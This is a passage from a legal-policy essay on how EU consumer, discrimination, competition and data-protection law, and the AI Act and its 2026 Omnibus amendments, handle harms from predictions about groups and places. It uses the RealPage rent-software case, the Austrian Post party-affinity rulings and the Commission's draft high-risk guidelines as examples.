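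In 2015 the CJEU held that UPC, a Hungarian cable company, could have engaged in a misleading practice by telling a subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period, even though the mistake affected only one person and UPC had not meant to mislead him. On the same reasoning, a landlord might well be responsible if its own chatbot gave tenants the wrong deadline for challenging a rent increase. The general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because its mistake concerns the tenant's contract with the landlord, not with the chatbot's provider. An authority would have a better case against the provider if the provider had advertised the chatbot as a reliable source of legal advice.

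The ticket seller's surcharge shows another limit, because businesses are largely free to set their own prices. Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. A buyer who learns this can go elsewhere only if another seller offers the ticket. The supermarket that raises its prices throughout a postcode has not personalised them, so it has nothing to disclose. Rules against misleading or pressuring consumers do not cover the bank that closes its branches, because it is doing neither.

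The Commission plans to update these rules through a Digital Fairness Act. In a 2024 review of consumer law, it estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It consulted the public between July and October 2025 on subjects including manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the text before it became law, so the Act offers no protection yet. A rule on unfair personalisation could help the ticket buyers, but probably not the supermarket's customers.

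### Discrimination law

A company discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It discriminates indirectly, even without intending to, if an apparently neutral rule puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer whose AI system defines good employees as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, the system will disadvantage them even if they are better at the job.

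Indirect discrimination is a promising basis for challenging decisions about places, although the leading European case, CHEZ (2015), also raised direct discrimination. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa put meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained that she couldn't read her meter. The CJEU held that the EU's race equality directive could protect her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

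The residents who lost their bank branches might have a similar claim. Suppose 60% of the people in the affected districts belong to an ethnic minority that makes up only 15% of the bank's customers. The bank would have to justify the closures, perhaps by showing that the branches lost money and that a cheaper service, such as a mobile branch, would not have worked. The residents would not need to show that the bank held data about them. But for services such as banking, EU discrimination law covers little beyond ethnic origin and sex, though many national laws go further.

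If the districts were ethnically mixed, the claim would probably fail. Wachter's article *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) deals with algorithmic groups like this, which match no protected characteristic. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or sad teenagers. Others have no ordinary description because they depend on patterns in people's clicks or web traffic. Wachter finds that discrimination law in Europe and North America protects neither kind, and argues that it should protect both.

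Wachter starts from the idea that the law often protects characteristics people cannot change. She argues that an algorithmic group can be just as hard to escape. Job applicants could easily switch web browsers, but they won't if they don't know that a model marks down people who use theirs. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability". It is more likely when a group is opaque, vague, unstable or invisible to its members, or when society has no concept of it.

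Wachter's theory is better at explaining what is unfair about such groups than at identifying which ones the law should protect. Companies make many statistical distinctions that customers never notice, and most of these do little harm. Requiring an employer or lender to justify such distinctions seems reasonable, but requiring it of a shop deciding who gets a dog food voucher would be excessive. The theory would probably need some limit based on the importance of what people stand to lose. With such a limit, it might cover the bank's mixed districts, though a court would first have to accept that residents of certain places form an algorithmic group.

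### Rent-setting software and competition law

RealPage, a Texas company, sells landlords software that recommends rents for their flats. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it under federal competition law, and they later added six large landlords to the case. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents, leases and occupancy, knowing that the software would use it to advise their rivals. The software pooled this data to make its recommendations, and landlords could set it to accept some of them automatically. The complaint quoted RealPage's description of its products as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its advice.

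Some lease records may have concerned identifiable tenants, but the alleged harm did not depend on that, because the software required data on rents, not on who lived in the flats. If the allegations were right, even a tenant whose landlord had never used RealPage could have paid more, because her landlord faced less competition. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected flats an average of $70 a month. Annex III of the AI Act does not list rent-setting, so a European version of the case could fall outside both the GDPR and the Act's high-risk duties.

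Under a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to:

- stop using competitors' confidential data when its software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old;
- stop using models that estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices;
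- accept a monitor appointed by the court.

RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine. In a separate class action by tenants, more than 20 landlords had agreed the previous month to pay over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest landlord in the country.

The terms limit what a company may do with pooled data and with a trained model, whether or not the data is personal. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want similar limits from purpose limitation, although the terms aim to protect competition.

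States have since gone further. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices using data from several owners, even if that data is public. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the ban violates free speech. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's prices. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting algorithms in 2025, but the governor vetoed it.

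EU competition law can cover similar conduct. In Eturas (2016), the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies announced a cap on online discounts. The CJEU held that agencies aware of the announcement could be presumed to have taken part in illegal coordination unless they distanced themselves from it.

These cases all required some form of coordination. A supermarket that buys figures on local spending and raises its own prices is not coordinating with anyone, and competition law would normally apply only if it dominated the market. If three supermarkets used the same software and fed it their confidential sales data, the case would look much more like RealPage. The bank has the same defence as the first supermarket if it chose its closures alone.

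### Acting after the harm

The RealPage case also shows how slow enforcement of these laws can be. The news organisation ProPublica reported on the software in October 2022. The government sued 22 months later and proposed a settlement 15 months after that, while tenants kept paying their rents. Compensation can repay tenants some of the money, but it is less useful to someone who has already moved away because she could not afford the flat.

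Proving the cause is often harder than it was in that case. Cofone discusses an objection by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti about hiring software that gradually narrows the opportunities of certain groups. Suppose a biased system reduces a woman's chance of an interview from 10% to 8% for each application. Over 50 applications, she can expect four interviews instead of five, but she cannot tell which employer would have interviewed her. Wachter gives an example in which an algorithm never shows some people the job advertisement.

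The need for a known victim is less of a problem when a public body can sue. In Feryn (2008), a case brought by Belgium's national equality body, the CJEU held that a company had discriminated when its director said publicly that it would not hire immigrants, although no rejected applicant had come forward. But the director's statement was direct evidence of the policy. An equality body would have much less evidence if an employer used a model to rank applicants.

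Damages may also be too small to change a company's behaviour. If 1% of the ticket buyers claimed back their 30 cents, the seller would pay €30,000 and keep €2.97 million. Cofone therefore wants collective liability, which representative actions might provide. Wachter thinks money is often the wrong remedy, since a company can treat damages as a cost of doing business. She prefers measures such as compulsory redesign, outside audits and product recalls. Enforcement after the event can go beyond payment. The RealPage settlement required redesign, and US regulators have ordered other companies to delete models.

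Cofone accepts that liability alone is not enough. The 2025 reply supports banning some high-risk practices and checking systems such as facial recognition before they are used, with liability for harms that nobody predicted. This is more defensible than relying on lawsuits alone, but less simple, because legislators would again have to decide which practices need rules in advance.

Supporters can still point out that legislators do not have to predict a technology for these laws to cover it. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main statute in the RealPage case, in 1890, and the government was still able to use it against a company that makes rent-setting software. Yet New York and California still passed laws about pricing algorithms, partly because it can be difficult to prove that companies agreed to coordinate when each of them dealt only with the same software supplier. Both states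 acted only after tenants had already been paying the rents the software recommended.

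## The view that overlapping rules are the larger problem

New York and California responded to rent-setting software by adding rules on top of competition law. Many European businesses and politicians think the EU does this too often. They complain that several laws cover the same system and that guidance arrives late, and they expect that another law protecting groups or society would add to the burden. Since 2025, the EU has changed more legislation in response to this view than in response to proposals to extend protection.

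### Several laws for one system

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for this view in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft data Omnibus, cites Draghi in arguing that accumulated rules have sometimes hurt competitiveness.

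The number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on any one company, but some of the overlaps are real. If hackers copy customer records from a bank's credit-scoring system, the bank may have to report the incident to the data protection authority under the GDPR and to its financial supervisor under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. A company that makes factory robots would have had to follow both the EU's machinery rules and the AI Act.

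Late guidance makes overlapping rules harder to follow. The AI Act's transparency duties for chatbots and generated content began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission published its guidelines on these duties on 20 July, leaving companies 13 days to read them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) identifies problems with technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply, as one reason for the delay to the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that businesses and others often wanted clearer guidance more than different rules, and promises at least ten sets of guidelines on the AI Act alone.

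The same reasoning counts against many proposals to close the gap. A duty to assess effects on inferred groups would cost companies money immediately, while nobody has measured how common the harm is and neither side has a good estimate. The ticket seller's 30-cent surcharge took €3 million from buyers. If each assessment cost €20,000, preventing one such surcharge for every 150 assessments would save buyers as much as companies spent. If only one system in 1,000 would have caused a comparable loss, companies would spend €20 million to save buyers €3 million.

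### Where the savings figure comes from

The European Commission expects the data Omnibus to save at least €1 billion a year, plus a one-off €1 billion, for a total of at least €5 billion over three years. Those savings add up to €4 billion over three years, so the Commission's total may include a fourth year or rely on unrounded figures. The estimate covers the whole proposal, including simpler cookie banners and incident reporting, so it does not show how much companies would save from a narrower definition of personal data.

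The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, because it considered the amendments targeted and technical. It relied mainly on its own analysis and often reused impact assessments from when the EU first adopted the laws. It also held focus groups with businesses and civil society organisations, partly to estimate compliance costs. Companies know their own costs best but have an interest in reporting high ones. The estimate may be too low in one respect, since it leaves out any new business that simpler rules make possible.

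Berjon, a specialist in technology policy, replies in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the administrative savings from all the EU's simplification packages come to less than €12 billion a year, or about 0.07% of GDP. Berjon thinks this is too little to justify changing a law that protects fundamental rights. The comparison with GDP is a little unfair, because few reforms look large next to a whole economy and because supporters of simplification care more about the products that companies never build, though nobody has reliably estimated that loss.

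### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, along with the data Omnibus. It wanted the start date of the AI Act's high-risk duties to depend on whether standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the duties under Annex III had been due to begin.

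Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year late. Orrick explains that a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the Annex III requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A developer that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years by making only small changes. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

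The AI Omnibus also removed some duplication. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, so the robot maker can concentrate on the machinery rules. The Commission will add requirements for AI to those rules. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can use simpler technical documentation.

Another change in the AI Omnibus could help detect harm to groups. To check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a lender usually needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, but the GDPR restricts the use of this data. The original AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use this data to find and correct bias. The AI Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised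 data would be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, delete it on time and record its reasons for using it.

The bank that closes its branches could use this permission if an AI system chose the districts and the bank wanted to know whether the closures mainly affected minority customers. But it has no duty to check, and a bad result might help customers sue it for discrimination. The check would also miss residents the bank has no data on.

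Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's plan to end registration for systems with a listed use that their providers declare not to be high-risk. Paul Weiss reports that they kept a simplified version of the requirement after objections from the EDPB and the EDPS. Without the register, an authority might not know which providers had relied on the exemption, or whose assessments to request.

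The law firm describes the final package as a "modest delay and clarification" for high-risk activities. That seems fair for most companies, especially since the same regulation added a ban on nudification apps. But the description understates the effect on people assessed by systems that reach the market before the new deadline.

### The proposed definition of personal data

The data Omnibus is more controversial. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that more than 130 civil society organisations and unions called it the largest rollback of digital rights the EU had attempted. Much of the dispute is about three sentences that the Commission wanted to add to the GDPR's definition of personal data. They would establish that:

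- information can be personal data for one organisation but not for another;
- information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use;
- information does not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

The proposal would also let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stops being personal for certain organisations. The EDPB would have eight weeks to give its opinion on each draft.

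The European Commission presented the new wording as a clarification based on the CJEU's case law, including EDPS v SRB, and promised the same level of protection. The first sentence of the new wording fits that judgment well. It is less clear that the second does, because it refers only to the organisation's own means of identifying somebody, whereas the GDPR's preamble currently includes means that "another person" might use. A company could argue that any help it might get from others in identifying somebody no longer counts.

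The third sentence goes further than the Court did. In Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel (2023), the CJEU held that if independent repairers and parts dealers can link a vehicle identification number to an owner, the number is personal data for them and, indirectly, for the manufacturer that supplies it. EDPS v SRB applied similar reasoning to transfers of coded data. The Commission's preamble would instead make such data personal "only for those third parties" that can identify someone.

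### One file, two companies

Suppose a bank gives an analytics firm 200,000 coded repayment records to use in the firm's own products. Each record contains a code, a postcode, a year of birth, an occupation and the number of missed payments. The bank has the key to the codes, but the firm has neither the key nor a list of names to compare with the records.

A data broker does have such a list. If only one dentist born in 1951 lives in a particular postcode, the broker can find her record and learn that she missed four payments. The table compares the CJEU's approach with the Commission's wording.

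| Who holds the file | CJEU's approach | Commission's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, with the key | Personal data | Personal data |
| Analytics firm that keeps the file to itself | Probably not personal data | Not personal data |
| Analytics firm that sells the file to the broker | Personal data for the purposes of the sale | Not personal data |
| Broker, after buying the file | Personal data | Personal data |

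The Commission's wording would therefore matter most when the firm sells the file. At present, the firm needs a legal basis for the sale and has to consider the borrowers' interests. Under the new wording, the GDPR would not apply to the firm, even if it knew what the broker could do. The bank would still have to tell borrowers about the firm, and the broker would have to comply with the GDPR once it had the file. But if the broker were outside the EU, regulators might struggle to enforce the GDPR against it, and the GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad would no longer apply to the firm.

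Berjon worries about this kind of trade in online advertising. An advertising company may know a phone only by a number, while a later buyer can identify its owner from where the phone spends each night. If the number and the phone's location history were not personal data for the advertising company, the company could sell them freely. Berjon argues that hostile governments and criminals could exploit such data, and cites the tracking of soldiers and political leaders.

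The change would matter less for predictions about districts. The analytics firm can probably already make those from the coded records without having to follow the GDPR, as long as it does not share the file.

### Other changes that affect predictive models

The data Omnibus would also define scientific research. The GDPR already allows organisations to reuse personal data for research, with safeguards, even if they collected it for another purpose. The Commission's definition includes research with a commercial aim, as long as it seeks to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing and meets ethical standards. An insurer might therefore describe a study of customers' voices and medical claims as research, and use the resulting model to set prices. The definition would move the law away from the purpose limits that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want.

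Another change would replace the national lists of processing that requires a data protection impact assessment with a single EU list. A company operating in five countries would no longer have to compare five lists, but the level of protection would depend on what the common list included. If it left out anonymisation, for example, organisations in the one country that now lists it would lose a reason to consider how their use of the anonymous data might affect others.

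Data protection authorities support some of the proposals too, although the EDPB and EDPS objected to the proposed definition of personal data. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the two bodies welcomed a single place to report incidents and a rule requiring companies to notify regulators only of data breaches that pose a high risk to people. They also supported defining scientific research, though they wanted a clearer definition.

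### The Council, Parliament and the state of talks

Governments opposed the new definition early. A Council draft dated 20 February 2026 removed it shortly after the EDPB and EDPS published their criticism, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In comments published by Table.Media (2026), France welcomed the decision to keep the existing definition as interpreted by the CJEU. Poland also welcomed it but was open to addressing the problem in another way.

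The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The position would keep the current definition and clarify both pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes) and when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*. Rudl considers the definition unchanged only in appearance, because the new pseudonymisation rules are meant to make it easier to train AI.

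The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, put the rules on pseudonymisation in a new Article 29a. The draft included a paragraph on passing coded data to someone who can identify the people concerned, as the analytics firm does when it sells its file to the broker. Keeping the definition would therefore not be enough to settle the firm's duties.

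Business groups were disappointed. In June, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by Sweden's main business confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, accused governments of abandoning simplification. The confederation complained that companies would face more uncertainty and have to rely more on non-binding guidance. The complaint is reasonable, because a company that follows such guidance can still lose in court. But the Commission's definition would have created uncertainty too, since two companies with the same file would each have to work out whom they could identify from it.

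Companies would also gain less from simpler incident reporting than the Commission intended. The Council replaced the proposed EU reporting point with one in each country, although it wants more consistent rules for cross-border incidents.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Almost all its political groups criticised the Commission's plans at an early hearing, according to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus*. In June, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. It largely preserved the safeguards for people's rights and automated decisions in an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR, some of which would strengthen privacy and others weaken it, according to the campaign site that publishes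 GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council had therefore not begun by early December 2026, and the existing GDPR still applies. National leaders had wanted agreement on all the pending Omnibus packages by the end of the year.

### Whether the changes widen the gap

Critics argue that a narrower definition of personal data and a delay to the AI Act would weaken protection under both laws. The effect is clearest where people rely on only one of them. An AI safety component that controls a water supply may involve no personal data, so the delay to the high-risk duties leaves the people who drink the water with less protection until December 2027. Car insurance pricing is not in Annex III, so drivers depend on the GDPR. If the Commission's definition became law, the GDPR might not cover a company that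 traded in coded driving records.

The definition could also weaken the AI Act indirectly, because a listed system that profiles people cannot be exempted from the high-risk duties, and profiling requires personal data. Suppose a company's software arranges coded benefit claims for caseworkers, and the company cannot identify the claimants. If the records were not personal data for the company, it could argue that it was not profiling anyone and that the software only did preparatory work for a human assessment, and it might then avoid the high-risk duties. The argument might fail because the benefits office knows who the claimants are, but the new definition would give the company a reason to try it.

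Other parts of the data Omnibus could make harm harder to discover. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. A driver who asks for her data to compare her pay with her colleagues' might have to convince the company that her request is not an abuse. Without such comparisons, she may never find out that an algorithm sets lower pay for some groups of drivers.

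Supporters reply that postponing a duty does not repeal it, and that companies could not have complied properly without standards. They also argue that the GDPR should concentrate on organisations able to identify people. If a company must follow the same rules whether it holds names or only codes, it has less reason to remove the names. The European Commission adds that lighter rules for low-risk processing would let organisations spend more on protecting people where the risks are high.

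The argument about standards is convincing for a limited delay, but less convincing for exempting systems already on the market, because their developers could adapt them once the standards were ready. The argument for rewarding pseudonymisation is also sound, but it does not require the Commission's third sentence. Lawmakers could relax the rules for a firm that keeps coded data to itself and still apply the GDPR when the firm sells the data to someone who can identify people.

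None of these changes gives the residents who lost their bank branches a new right, but most take nothing from them either, because neither law protected them. Simplification conflicts with closing the gap mainly when it changes what a law covers. The Commission could, for example, let the bank report a cyberattack once instead of twice without affecting anybody's protection. The Commission is now conducting a Digital Fitness Check, a wider review of how EU digital rules work together, and plans further proposals before its term ends in 2029. The review focuses on the combined burden on businesses and its effect on competitiveness, so it is more likely to identify overlapping duties than harms that no duty covers.

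## When a prediction about a group becomes data about a person

The views differ first on when harm occurs. An accident rate or a default rate describes a group without naming anyone. Somebody may later attach it to a named person, who from then on has rights under data protection law. People who trust the existing law expect most harm to come after that step, when an organisation treats someone worse because of the prediction. People who want to protect groups think some of the harm comes earlier. Austrian authorities and courts spent seven years on a case about this step against the country's postal service.

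### Party affinities at Austrian Post

Austrian Post delivers mail and sells addresses to advertisers. From 2017 it paid polling institutes to run anonymous surveys asking people whether they were interested in election advertising. The institutes also recorded respondents' age, education, income and place of residence.

*TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, describes the next steps. The company divided the population into marketing groups by demographic traits and address. For each group, it used the surveys and regional election results to calculate how likely members were to want advertising from each of five parties. It then placed named people in the groups and gave each person their group's values, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". It supplied these "party affinities" to customers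 together with names, addresses and dates of birth, and it asked nobody for consent.

Suppose the surveys suggested that men in their fifties with a vocational qualification in one rural district were keen to hear from a certain party. The company's files would give a man who fitted that description a "high" affinity for that party, even if he had always voted for a rival.

After press reports, the Austrian data protection authority opened an investigation in January 2019. A month later it ordered the company to stop using the affinities and delete them. The company went to court, arguing that the affinities weren't personal data.

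### The argument from averages

*TE Bvwg Erkenntnis 2021/5/20 W214 2226350-1* (2021), a ruling by the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) in a parallel case, sets out the argument at length. A woman had asked Austrian Post for her data and found party affinities in it. The company replied that each value was an average for a marketing group, which it had merely ascribed to her. It said that anyone with the same traits in the same area would get the same value. It also argued that the figures described groups because different addresses could produce different affinities.

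The company compared its method with the averages that Statistics Austria, the national statistics office, calculates for small squares on a map. It also argued that if an election analyst reports that a certain percentage of men under 44 lean towards the conservative ÖVP, no individual man in that group can demand that the figure stay secret. Finally, it argued that the woman could never show that her value was wrong, because it did not depend on her opinions. Since the GDPR gives people a right to correct their data, the company reasoned, data that nobody can correct must fall outside it.

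Nowak counters the last point, because a candidate's exam answers are personal data even though he cannot use the right of correction to improve them. The comparison with election analyses is harder to dismiss, because newspapers could hardly publish a map of election results if a group average counted as personal data about everyone in the group.

The data protection authority replied that Austrian Post had saved the value in the woman's own record and had sent it to her when she asked for her data. It added that Austrian Post could not have personalised advertising without linking the value to her.

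In December 2021 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sided with the authority. The judges held that a probability attached to a named person is information about that person, regardless of its accuracy or how the company calculated it. The probability also affected people, because parties would use it to decide whether to send them more or less advertising. Election analyses generally fall outside data protection law because nobody ties the figures to individuals. The judges thought these points were clear enough that they didn't need to ask the CJEU.

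Austria's Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, had stated the test eight months earlier in a lawsuit over the same data. The test is whether a company makes a statement about a group or marks an individual as a member of one. As an example of marking individuals, the court described a firm that stores advertising data and assigns the residents of a street to a purchasing-power class because of who lives there. So a label calculated for a whole street can become personal data once a company records it for the residents.

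Both courts also held that the affinities revealed political opinions and were therefore specially protected data under the GDPR. In the Lithuanian case about partners' names, the deduction had been close to certain, but the Austrian courts applied the same protection to a mere probability, because a person can suffer discrimination for an opinion that others only suspect. The Supreme Court accepted, however, that a vague possibility of inferring someone's politics would not be enough.

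### The table behind the score

In April 2021 a man asked a credit bureau for the data it held on him. He argued that the statistics behind his credit score were also personal data, because the bureau had chosen them based on his age and place of residence. The Federal Administrative Court agreed in November 2025, relying on the party affinity cases, and ordered the bureau to give him the statistics.

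The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reversed that ruling on 11 June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. The score is personal data, but general statistics do not become personal data just because a bureau used them to calculate it. The court left open whether the bureau must disclose those statistics under the separate right to learn the logic of an automated decision. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment makes a claim under that right fairly promising, but only people with a score can bring one.

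In Austria, then, a group rate becomes data about a person when somebody copies it from the table into her file. The table can influence thousands of people, but each of them can see only what has been copied into her own file.

### What the label cost

A man sued Austrian Post for €1,000 because the company had recorded a high affinity between him and a political party, JD Supra reports. The party was the right-wing populist FPÖ. According to the claimant's submission to the CJEU, published by the privacy group noyb (2022), the Austrian court found that he was annoyed, angry and insulted, but could establish only temporary emotional harm. The company had not shared the recorded affinity with anyone, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise* (2023).

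The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the claim (C-300/21) in May 2023. Its two main findings were that breaking the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, and that a claimant who has suffered emotional harm does not have to prove a minimum level of seriousness (CJEU, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right*, 2023). The second finding mattered in Austria, where the consumer association VKI (2023) had lost its own case against Austrian Post because the court considered the harm too slight.

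A claimant still has to prove some harm and show that the unlawful processing caused it. A man who discovers that he has been given an insulting label can do this by showing that it upset him. Someone who never learns about her label will not be upset by it, even if it changes how organisations treat her.

The fine took much longer to settle. The authority fined Austrian Post €18 million in October 2019, partly because it had also used data on how often people received parcels and moved house (EDPB, 2019). The Federal Administrative Court overturned the fine in November 2020, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof then annulled that decision. The lower court reconsidered the case and set the fine at €16 million in December 2024, according to the law firm CMS. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reduced it to a final €13 million in June 2026. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine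 Over Political Profiling* puts the number of people assigned political affinities at about 2.2 million, so the fine came to roughly €5.90 per person.

According to a summary of the ruling, Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), the company's data protection staff had checked the affinities and wrongly concluded that they were not personal data, so they never asked whether the data was sensitive. The court still found gross negligence, but it counted the check in the company's favour, which is part of the reason for the lower fine. After this ruling, other companies have less excuse for the same mistake.

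### Places and flows in the Commission's draft guidelines

The Austrian cases concern the GDPR. The AI Act draws a similar line, at least as the European Commission interprets it in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published for consultation on 19 May 2026.

The rules on police software show the difference most clearly. Article 5 bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or a personality assessment. A system that estimates a suspect's risk of reoffending, using facts linked to an actual crime, is high-risk. But software that predicts where and when burglaries are likely is neither banned nor high-risk, provided it doesn't link the prediction to identifiable people. The European Commission explains that the Annex III entry concerns assessments of natural persons, "not geospatial predictions". Systems that give neighbourhoods a criminality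 score are also left off the list, on the same condition.

So do systems that predict where people will become victims. The European Commission reasons that they assess people only "by virtue of them being in a risky area". That is true, but residents might object to being assessed on that basis. The same guidance introduces the police entries by citing the imbalance of power between police and public and the risk of surveillance and arrest. Scoring a street can contribute to surveillance of the people who live there, even if no resident is scored.

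Similarly, border software that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, using proxies such as nationality, is high-risk, while software that forecasts migration flows or helps an authority plan staffing is not.

In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI system uses the country of origin, the route and current disease data to flag an arriving group as a health risk. If the authority then tests or quarantines everyone on the flight, the system is not high-risk, because it has not assessed any particular passenger. It would be high-risk if it picked out some passengers for different treatment. Quarantine restricts a healthy passenger's freedom equally in both cases.

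The second example uses number plates and travel times. The system is high-risk if it alerts guards that a named traveller took suspiciously long between two points, but not if it sends the vehicle for a technical inspection, even when the guards then check the passengers as a matter of routine. The classification would depend on whether the alert was about a passenger or the car, although the passenger could go through the same check either way.

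### An overstay rate, stage by stage

The guidelines also describe a system that calculates how often travellers overstay their visas, by route and season, and applies the result to named people. Suppose that 10,000 people fly on route A in a summer and 400 overstay, a rate of 4%. On route B the rate is 1%. The table shows how those rates get from the records to the passport desk. In this example, the authority built the system only to produce statistics and added the flagging of travellers later.

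| Stage | GDPR | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| The authority collects entry and exit records | Applies | Do not apply |
| An AI system calculates rates by route and season | Applies to the calculation, but not to rates that identify nobody | Do not apply |
| The authority moves officers to the gate for route A | Gives travellers no rights over the rates | Do not apply |
| Software attaches the 4% rate to a named traveller and flags her | Applies, because this is profiling | Apply |
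| An officer sends her for further checks because of the flag | Applies to the data about her | Apply |

The second stage has an exception for small numbers, as with the engineers' pay. The European Commission warns that statistics can still be personal data if they aren't aggregated enough.

The fourth stage is equivalent to what Austrian Post did when it copied a group's values into a person's file. The Commission would again assess a split system as a whole, even if the part that applies the rates to passengers is ordinary software rather than AI.

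The GDPR's rules on profiling apply when somebody processes data about a particular traveller, whereas the AI Act requires the provider to classify a system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it. An authority that already planned the flags would therefore be building a high-risk system from the first stage. One that said it only wanted statistics would not, though a colleague could apply its rates to passengers years later.

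Such a flag is also a poor predictor of what any one traveller will do. If the system flags everybody on route A, 96 of every 100 people flagged would have left on time. The law gives them some way to object once the flag exists, but at the third stage they have nothing to object to.

### Harm before anyone has a score

Whether the third stage causes harm depends on what the officers do. Suppose 10,000 people use each gate over the summer, and officers have time to question 1,000 passengers in total. Without the forecast, they question 500 randomly chosen passengers at each gate. With it, they question 900 on route A and 100 on route B.

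The forecast makes the checks more efficient, because officers would question about 37 future overstayers instead of 25. But a passenger on route A is nine times as likely to be questioned as a passenger on route B. Of the 900 people questioned on route A, 864 would have left on time, and nobody has assessed any of the 900 individually. If most passengers on route A belong to one ethnic group, they may well feel that the border authority has singled them out.

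I think a few minutes of questions is a small harm that becomes serious with repetition, for instance for someone who flies the route every month to see her parents. Some people would not call it harm, because the burden is small and any authority with limited staff has to choose where to send them.

Crime forecasts have a further problem, because the police help produce the records the software learns from. Consider a hypothetical case in which two streets each have 100 drug deals a month. Normal patrols record one deal in ten, and twice as many patrols would record one in five. One month, officers happen to record 12 deals on the first street and 10 on the second. The software recommends doubling patrols on the first street, and the next month officers record about 20 deals there and 10 on the second. The first street now appears to have twice as much drug dealing as the second, although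 only the number of police has changed.

The effect should be weaker for burglary, the Commission's example of a place-based forecast, because victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. A tool that covers only crimes reported by victims is easier to defend than one that also uses data on stops and drug arrests, but the draft guidelines treat them alike.

The ethnographic research on hotspot policing in Delhi found the same loop in practice. Ethnography can show how a loop works, but it is not a good way to estimate how many extra stops the loop causes. Forecasts can also help the people they concern. Residents of a street with many burglaries may want more patrols, and some would complain if the police ignored the forecast.

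### Contesting the stop and contesting the map

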